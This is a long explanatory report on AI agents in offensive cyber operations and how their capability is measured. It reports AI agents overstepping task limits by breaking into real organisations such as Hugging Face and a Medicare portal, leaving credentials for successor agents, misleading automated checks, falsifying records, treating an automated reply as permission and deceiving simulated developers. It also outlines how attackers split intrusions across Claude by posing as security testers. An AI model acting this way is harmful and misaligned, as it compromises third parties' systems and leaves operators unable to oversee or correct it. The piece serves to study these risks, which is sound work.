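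Other developers besides OpenAI have been affected. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, with the earliest incident in April. Meta and Google have also had test incidents.

In a wrongly configured test, unlike in the Medicare case, an agent told to attack a practice target may reach a real one and have no way of telling the difference. The real system is compromised either way, but the agent's behaviour is much less worrying if it believed it was still inside the exercise. In the Hugging Face case, many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the company's systems were out of bounds, so that excuse does not apply to them.

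Lists of incidents also don't show how often agents behave this way. In a rare count, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs with live internet access. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8 percent. An unsanctioned action need not be a break-in, and a rate measured under AISI's test conditions can't be applied to everyday use. But it is high enough that a company running thousands of agents should expect some unsanctioned actions.

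### What each intrusion reached and who found it

These are the intrusions by OpenAI's agents for which the dates are clearest.

| Target | Task given | What the agents reached | Who noticed, and after how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | Research public spending on medicines | Public and non-public files; no evidence of access to patient records | OpenAI, after 54 days |
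| OpenAI's shared software store, 26 June | Exploit a specified flaw in a test program | Administrator control | OpenAI: first alert after one day, full extent after nine |
| Another customer's application on the cloud service Modal, 9 July | As above | Full control of the customer's workspace, but not of Modal's platform | Hugging Face, which alerted Modal after four days |
| Hugging Face, 11 July | As above | 41 production servers, four private code repositories, internal credentials | Hugging Face, within about two days; OpenAI linked it to its agents after nine |
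| OpenAI's research infrastructure, 19 July | As above | Administrator control of a group of servers, and stored credentials | OpenAI, the same day |

Hugging Face was unusual among the victims in detecting its breach itself. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. That breach would have stayed hidden longer if the Hugging Face attack had not prompted OpenAI to review its past records. India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, found that no affected organisation in India had detected the intrusion itself. This kind of table cannot include intrusions that neither the operator nor the victim has noticed, so the true number is probably higher.

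### Overzealous agents or a loss of control?

Most people who have studied the Hugging Face attack see it as overzealous work on an assigned task. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but he was referring to the company, not its agents.

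OpenAI's review of the research model's training supports this reading. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took administrator rights on its machine and changed the clock, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. An agent that has learned to treat access restrictions as part of the problem to solve may do the same on other people's systems.

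Overzealousness does not explain everything. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others, which is hard to describe as single-minded pursuit of an assigned task. Coordinators looked for agents near the end of their computing budgets and pressed them to volunteer, and one of those agents wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective."

The agents also went ahead although many recognised that the attack was out of scope. One noted this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Restraint was rare. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third thought of emailing a researcher to ask for data, but first asked the message board for consent and dropped the idea after another agent objected. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents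 that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Agents often tried to mislead automated checks, and some falsified small parts of their records, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

Whether this was an early loss of control depends on what the phrase means. OpenAI lost control for much of the period from May to July in the sense that it did not know what its agents were doing. But the evidence suggests that it could still stop them. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down the research model. It initially missed one version of a related model, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

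The access outlasted the agents that had gained it, which should worry operators most. Agents near the end of their runs left notes for their successors. On 19 July, agents based on another internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the software store. Stopping an agent is therefore not enough if later agents can find its notes and credentials.

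Overzealousness better explains the agents' motive, and a temporary loss of control describes OpenAI's position fairly well. There is much less support for the stronger claim that the agents had lasting aims of their own and were working against their operator to achieve them. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that was outside the agreed scope.

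### No sign of a plan to hold military access

In the cases where the task is known, the agents chose their targets because of the task. They went to Hugging Face because they thought it held material about their test, and to the Medicare portal because it held spending statistics. An agent planning to hold access to a military network would have to choose that network without a task that pointed there, and keep its access after the task ended. No public account of these cases describes an agent doing this.

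The Hugging Face agents set up ways to keep their access, but they used them to work on the test. One of the most active coordinators sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's servers and the test's target programs. They found none, and the coordinator then seems to have abandoned the attack, whereas an agent that valued access for its own sake would have had good reason to continue. However, the coordinator's run ended soon afterwards, so it may have stopped because it had used up its budget.

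A military system could still become a target in the same way the Medicare portal did. An agent asked to compare countries' defence spending might be denied access to data on a defence ministry's website and try to get round the block. A public website is very different from SIPRNet, but the ministry would still have an intruder that nobody had sent, and it might find out only from the company that ran the agent.

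## How do attackers use AI against government networks?

Attackers mostly use AI agents for the long, repetitive parts of an intrusion, such as surveying a network or sorting stolen files. People still choose the targets, and in some campaigns they approve the riskiest steps. The public cases show fairly clearly that AI lets attackers work faster and at a larger scale, but they are weaker evidence that it gives attackers skills they lacked. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security products.

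Attackers also use AI before an intrusion begins. In 67 percent of the 832 cases of AI-enabled cyber threats that Anthropic examined from March 2025 to March 2026, hackers had used AI to prepare an attack, for example by writing malicious software, according to Inc.'s *AI Is Changing How Cyber Attacks Happen* (2026). In the campaigns below, AI agents also worked on the victims' own systems.

### GTG-1002: spying through Claude

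A Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 targets in 2025. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It said the AI agents had got into government agencies but did not name the agencies, so the public cannot tell whether a defence ministry was among the victims.

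The group built its system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An operator entered a target, and the system split the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. The work was divided roughly as follows, with times from two examples Anthropic gave.

| Stage | Claude | Human operators |
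|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organisations and deceived Claude about the purpose |
| Surveying networks | Catalogued systems and looked for flaws | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Prepared and carried out the attack, in 1 to 4 hours | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack, in 2 to 10 minutes |
| Moving through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Approved access to especially sensitive systems |
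| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, in 2 to 6 hours | Approved what to take, in 5 to 20 minutes |

Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. That figure measures the AI's share of the work rather than its share of the decisions. A person's approval of an attack on a ministry takes a few minutes and barely affects the percentage, even though the attack would not go ahead without it.

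Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have logins that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This was probably less of an obstacle by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents completed the Hugging Face intrusion without anyone checking their work.

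In this campaign, AI added speed and scale. At the peak of the activity, Claude made thousands of requests, running several operations per second, and worked on many targets in parallel. Most of the tools it used were ordinary open-source security programs. Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could now attempt similar attacks, but GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the case does not show that AI enables beginners to carry them out.

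The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, contains a similar warning about less sophisticated criminal groups. The briefing is hard to count as independent evidence because its wording is so close to Anthropic's, although the service, unlike Anthropic, sells nothing.

Anthropic had mixed incentives in publishing the case. Admitting that spies had misused Claude was embarrassing, but the company also argued that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence, which is a reason to buy it. Outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90 percent figure without Anthropic's records.

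### Taiwan: "end-to-end" or "near-autonomous"?

In early July 2026, attackers spent about four days inside Taiwanese government systems. They mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream reconstructed the attack from an online archive of 1,395 files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, which drew on a Financial Times report.

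The attackers ran up to eight agents at once. Their system ranked its options and reranked them as it learned more. When one approach failed, it assigned another agent to search the internet for an alternative. The campaign later spread to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and some government suppliers, but it is unclear from the published accounts how far the attackers got into these later targets.

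Dream's researchers called this the first observed end-to-end autonomous cyberattack on a government target. The trade publication SC Media reported that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs initially declined to discuss the incident, then confirmed an AI-assisted attack. The confirmation supports Dream's account but does not establish how autonomous the attack was.

Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, preferred the description "near-autonomous rather than completely independent". He pointed out that people had selected the targets, set the objectives and assembled the software. They had also reportedly got the underlying model to treat the operation as an authorised test.

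Much of this disagreement is about where an attack begins. People plainly made the decision to attack Taiwan, but the published accounts mention no human approvals after the agents started work, so Dream's description may be fair if the attack is counted from that point. The Taiwan campaign falls between two other cases in how much people were involved. GTG-1002's operators stepped in repeatedly to approve the next stage, while no person chose the target in the Hugging Face attack.

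The agents did not need exceptional skill to get in. According to Surace, an interface without a login exposed a staff directory, and many accounts had predictable passwords. A patient human could have exploited the same weaknesses but would probably have taken longer to work through so many accounts and systems. Matt Hartman of Merlin Group, another executive quoted by SC Media, thought the attack's low cost mattered more than its autonomy.

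Dream sells cybersecurity, and its chief strategy officer used the case to warn that every government should assume it is under permanent automated attack. The experts SC Media quoted were also security executives. Surace's objection still carries some weight, because he was playing down a claim that would help his industry sell its products.

Dream's claim to a "first" depends heavily on the word "autonomous". Trend Micro, also a security company, found that another group had used an AI agent to help compromise six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The agent helped at every stage from first access to lateral movement, and in some cases the group stole the data it wanted.

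### Thailand: an agent left to work alone

*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes a similar operation, which the security company Hunt.io and the journalist Bob Diachenko found. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, a server in Hong Kong left 585 of the attackers' files publicly accessible. The files included stolen credentials, attack programs, a custom program for controlling infected machines, and logs from Hermes, a free AI agent that also appeared in the Taiwan campaign.

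The operator had run Hermes in "YOLO" mode, which lets the agent run dangerous commands without asking for permission. Hermes could therefore work unattended, without the approvals that slowed GTG-1002. The operator still gave it instructions, including one to list the contents of a directory that held personnel records.

Hunt.io concluded that the agent had largely driven the attack, but the evidence shows only that it surveyed machines the attackers could already reach. Five logs in a folder of the agent's results show it looking for ways to gain higher privileges and listing programs and files. Hunt.io could not establish how the attackers first got in, so the agent may have had no part in the break-in. The researchers also found no evidence that the ministry's files had left the network, although they could see only what the attackers had left exposed.

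This evidence suggests that the AI mainly saved the operator time. Other attackers have divided the work between AI and humans similarly. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran the Hermes agent with a DeepSeek model. The agent found targets and started attacks without human intervention, but the attacks with confirmed results were manual.

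Hunt.io has a commercial interest too, and its report includes searches to run in its own product. But the company published technical details, such as file fingerprints and server addresses, that other researchers can compare with their own data. The Thai ministry had not commented publicly, according to Playtech's *Un agent AI a atacat singur rețeaua unui minister* (2026). Hunt.io had only low to medium confidence that the operator spoke Chinese or knew it well.

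The Taiwanese and Thai cases came to light through attackers' files that turned up online, and Trend Micro relied on leaked conversations for the Mexican one. More careful attackers would leave less behind, so the known cases may overrepresent careless ones.

### ARTEX and the FBI's alert

ARTEX packages this way of working into one program. A user describes a goal in ordinary words, and the program's agents turn it into commands and run them. It connects to outside AI models, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and DeepSeek, and has none of its own. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing.

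The FBI said in its 13 November alert that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including government and defence. *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports the FBI's assessment that the tool is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. It can also map which organisations trust one another and use a weak supplier to reach a stronger target. This matters for military networks because they depend heavily on contractors.

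The FBI's alert is a useful check on the companies' claims because the FBI does not sell security products. Its best-known figure, privileged access in under three hours, describes the fastest intrusions, not the average, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026).

Counts of targets can also make ARTEX look more successful than it was. In an attack through the software company ConnectWise, hackers tried to enter the systems of more than 2,250 customers, but the security company Huntress identified 162 that they had compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Huntress's number is a minimum. iAfrica also reported that a Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, though published figures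 for that campaign differ. Attackers who can try hundreds of targets with little effort may accept a low success rate.

The bureau also said that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. This is the most direct official claim that AI adds skill. Cases such as the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions do not prove this claim, because the victims lacked basic protections such as a second login check. The FBI itself emphasized speed in a post on X quoted by ABC News, which described attackers running "familiar techniques at machine speed".

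Besides the breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA and ODNI, attackers reportedly used ARTEX to break into the European Commission, which took its personnel and medical-reimbursement applications offline, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*.

The most direct reported link to a military organisation is an intrusion "targeting" the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command. IBTimes UK attributed this to Nextgov, a US publication on government technology, but gave no details of the system or the outcome. The word "targeting" does not make clear whether the attackers got in.

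ARTEX makes many rapid attempts, which can set off alarms, but defenders have difficulty responding before the intruders reach their goal. Amazon executives told DiMolfetta that attackers can also blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces.

### How the capability spreads

Anyone can download much of the software behind these campaigns. Hermes and OpenClaw, the two agent programs used against Taiwan, are general-purpose tools not designed for hacking. Such software is hard to withdraw after its release. The developer of ARTEX denied responsibility for the attacks and removed the code from GitHub in October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition continued to circulate, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.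 That count may include panels run by legitimate testers, and it omits panels behind firewalls.

The software still needs a model, and attackers have obtained commercial ones by deception, as GTG-1002 did, and by theft. Amazon described Chinese-linked groups that stole keys to AI services and used them to run agents that searched for more keys, at the victims' expense. A developer can ban an account when it notices misuse, as Anthropic did, but activity on a stolen key may at first look like an ordinary customer's.

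Attackers can run open-weight models on their own machines, so there may be no account to ban. The FBI found that DeepSeek's open-weight Flash models were dominant in the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. It attributed this to the models' abilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when users described an attack as a security test.

The UK's AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models, which only their developers can run, by four to seven months on cyber tasks. An FBI official, Todd Hemmen, also warned that open models were increasingly matching the leading systems at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Open Source For You's *FBI Flags Open Source AI As Emerging Cyber Threat*.

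AISI's estimate covers test tasks, and two models with the same score may perform differently on a defended network. The lag could also change with the next open-weight or closed release. The practical gap may be smaller for attackers, because a closed model may refuse to help them, whereas they can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model they run themselves. It may be larger for a group that cannot afford the hardware to run a large model. The popularity of the cheap DeepSeek models suggests that many attackers do not need the strongest model.

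## How is an AI's offensive cyber capability measured?

Researchers measure an AI model's offensive cyber capability by giving it tasks with a checkable goal, such as retrieving a hidden file, and counting how often it succeeds. The tasks range from puzzles about a single flaw to attacks on a simulated company network. Broader tasks are closer to a real intrusion, but they take longer and cost more, so researchers usually run them only a few times. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AISI. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest network it had built, although no security staff were defending it.

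### Security puzzles

The narrowest tests are security puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. In each one, the model has to exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its original code).

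Models have improved quickly at these tasks. Their success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT). No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

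Small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the difference between the two published scores for Mythos Preview.

Puzzles are easy to repeat, and a computer can score them. But each tests a skill in isolation and is guaranteed to contain a weakness. A real intruder may face hundreds of machines without knowing which, if any, has a useful flaw.

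### Known and unknown flaws

Tests such as ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, measure whether a model can produce a working exploit for a known flaw. A good score suggests that the model could help attackers use a published flaw before organisations have installed the fix, but it does not show that the model could have found the flaw itself. Some tasks may be unsolvable, so the highest possible score may be well below 100 percent.

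Finding unknown flaws is harder to test because testers have no list of flaws to check the model's answers against. The security company Irregular uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and gives the model an objective whose completion Irregular can verify. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than an earlier model on the easy, medium and hard challenges. Neither model solved any of the most difficult ones, which Irregular calls "Elite".

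OpenAI has published stronger claims about Astra. It says the model found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user's privileges to full control. It also says the model built a working attack that escaped a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI used these results as part of its case for placing Astra in its highest category of cyber risk.

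A working exploit for a previously unknown flaw is strong evidence of capability, because others can check that it works. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed a flaw or there may have been none within its reach. Nobody can calculate what share of the flaws a model found, because nobody knows how many the software contains. An exploit for a program also does not by itself give access to a network, because the attacker still has to reach a machine that runs the program.

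### The Last Ones

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine separate skills into one long attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with a protected internal database. To finish, the model has to survey the network, collect logins, move between machines, reverse-engineer software and steal the data. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

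The model starts with access to the network and a set of ordinary hacking tools. In the main comparisons, AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The number of tokens is a rough measure of how much computing a run takes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May figures, although Digital Watch had earlier reported 2 of 10.

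In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published results for the open-weight model Kimi K3, which reached step 17 on average. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and of the two best closed models, one had by then finished 6 of its 10 runs and the other 7, according to TechInformed.

Completing 16 of 32 steps is less than half the work because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that stops at step 31 fails to get the data, though in a real network it might already have stolen enough logins to do serious harm.

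The Last Ones is easier than a real network. AISI designed it to contain a route to the database. It has no active defenders and lacks security tools that companies often use, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access.

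### Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure to finish was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs.

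Zero Energy, the range AISI described in December, is much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI spent five months building it with the US security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately include a route to the target. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route.

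To succeed, a model had to provide a reusable credential for the research network's administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

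Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. The institute had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start, although they had no logins. Engadget's statement that the model "found its own way in" therefore gives it too much credit. AISI called this starting position "assumed compromise", in a passage quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. As with the Mythos test on classified systems, the result is weak evidence that the models could get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting positions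 separately in the next version.

Other conditions also made the task easier. The range had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

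AISI describes its results as a minimum, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could improve them. That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, but a model with a perfect score on Zero Energy could still do worse against a real company, where staff might notice the intruder and the router might be set up correctly.

On 25 November, AISI's public list of updates had no post on a cyber test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4. Their absence from the comparison is not evidence of how well they would do.

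### What can ten runs show?

A success rate from ten runs is very imprecise, so the last column gives the exact 95 percent interval for each result, calculated from the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Completed runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
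| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true success rate of 7 percent would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding at least 3 times, and a model with a true rate of 65 percent would have about the same chance of succeeding at most 3 times. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

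Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 completed runs could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 37 percent of the time, given nine successes in twenty runs. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is additional evidence that it was better.

Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview also have overlapping intervals. Their average numbers of steps, 16 and 22, are probably more informative than their numbers of completed runs, because failed runs also count toward the average. Luck is much less likely to explain the gap on Zero Energy, where the two Astra models solved all 23 runs that they completed and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

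The intervals account only for chance variation between runs on the same range. They do not account for important ways the range may differ from a real network, and more runs would not reduce that uncertainty.

### Repeated attempts against a real target

An attacker who can run a model once can often run it several times. If each run independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that five runs all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 83 percent.

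That figure depends on the estimate of 30 percent, which is uncertain. The interval for 3 successes in 10 extends from 7 to 65 percent. Over five runs, the chance of at least one success would be about 30 percent at the bottom of that interval and more than 99 percent at the top.

The calculation also assumes each run faces the same network in the same state. This is true on a range, which researchers can reset. On a real network, the first attempt may set off an alarm, after which defenders may change passwords, fix the flaw or disconnect machines. Suppose the first attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, but its failure alerts the defenders and reduces the chance to 5 percent for each of the next four attempts. The chance of at least one success is then about 43 percent, roughly half of what the simple calculation gives.

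Repeated attempts to break into a network can fail to be independent even if nobody is monitoring the network. Suppose a model always breaks into three networks out of ten and never into the other seven. Its overall success rate is 30 percent, but five attempts on the same network are no better than one. Something similar happened on the Cooling Tower range, where the first Mythos Preview kept getting stuck in the same part.

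Failed attempts can also help an attacker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared logins and notes, so later agents could start from what earlier ones had learned. Whether repeated attempts become easier or harder depends on whether the attacker or the defender learns faster.

The simple calculation works somewhat better for attacks on many organisations, such as those by ARTEX users, because an alarm at one company may not alert the next, and the attacker may not care which one is compromised. A defence network, by contrast, is a single target whose owner can react after the first attempt.

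### The cyber time horizon

A model's cyber time horizon is the length of task at which it would succeed 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI calculates it by estimating that time for each of its narrow tasks and running the models on them. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI would therefore expect the model to succeed at 80 percent of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. It applies only to tasks like those in the suite, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others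 that people find hard.

AISI tracks how long the horizon takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to about 94 minutes at the faster one.

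Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks could not settle the question, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. A model that solves nearly every task might have a horizon slightly or much longer than the suite can measure.

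One remedy is to increase the difficulty until the model fails. Stormbreaker, a US Department of Energy testing tool, can do this with a scenario, so testers find the model's limit rather than just recording a pass.

The earlier trend does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out moves AISI's estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0. A separate Lyptus Research study with ten professional security experts found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In that study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours at a 50 percent success rate. These horizons cannot be compared directly with AISI's figures, because a model's horizon is longer when it needs to succeed only half the time.

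AISI and Lyptus used similar methods, so their agreement is better evidence of how fast AI is improving at the tasks they tested than of the danger to real networks. AISI says the evidence does not show how these capabilities would translate to defended, real-world systems.

### How much does a model help a human attacker?

Puzzles, ranges and time horizons usually measure a model working alone, whereas GTG-1002's operators worked with Claude. To measure how much a model helps its users, an uplift study gives the same task to people with and without the model and compares how many succeed or how long they take.

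Researchers can estimate how much an AI helps attackers by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. In an invented example, 10 of 50 beginners break into a practice network without AI and 20 of another 50 do so with it, so the estimated benefit is 20 percentage points. A study like this could test the FBI's claim about how much ARTEX helps unskilled users. The result might be very different for professionals, who already know much of what the model could tell them.

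Uplift studies are slow and need many volunteers, who may be less persistent than real attackers. Their results can also go out of date soon after publication if a much better model appears. In early 2026 AISI published a framework for measuring how text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

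Tests of a model working alone don't measure how much it would help a skilled person. A model that fails a cyber range on its own might finish it if a skilled person helped at the one point where it got stuck, and one that does well alone might add little to what a professional can already do.

### Capability and propensity

The cyber ranges measure a model's capability, which is what it can do when given tools and instructions. They do not measure its propensity, which is how likely it is to act without being told, because testers instruct the model to attack the network. A perfect score on Zero Energy is therefore no evidence that a model would attack a network unprompted. Attackers who direct a model can supply the goal, but an AI that broke into a defence network on its own initiative would need both the capability and the propensity.

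In September 2026, AISI published a test of propensity. AISI asked models to carry out a security test with a limited scope and recorded whether they attacked targets outside that scope. It looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software that others will later install. The whole environment was simulated, and the models could not reach any real network.

GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that the model often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning,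 then exceeded them.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor could have refused, so the test may overstate how often Astra would go ahead where people answer its questions. The results may better reflect how it would behave at companies that let agents run unattended.

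AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that anything not listed was out of scope. The behaviour became much less common, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Unclear instructions seem to explain much of the 29.2 percent, though not all of it.

Capability affects the result too, because only completed attacks count. An older model that tried just as often but failed more would score lower. AISI found that Astra also carried out more unsanctioned attack activity in general, so skill alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

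OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. Both sets of results could be correct, because a model may respect boundaries in one situation and ignore them in another, depending on its instructions, how hard the task is and what the forbidden route offers. AISI used information from earlier incidents to design its scenarios, so they are a good check of whether a known kind of failure can recur. Neither test measures how often this happens in everyday use, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the more favourable result.

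### Safeguards, computing budgets and models that recognise a test

AISI switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block misuse, for both Zero Energy and the supply-chain simulation. OpenAI, describing other AISI tests, says the reason is to measure underlying capability. The scores may therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the models. They better indicate what is available to an attacker who has got past the safeguards, or to a developer that removes them for its own tests, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

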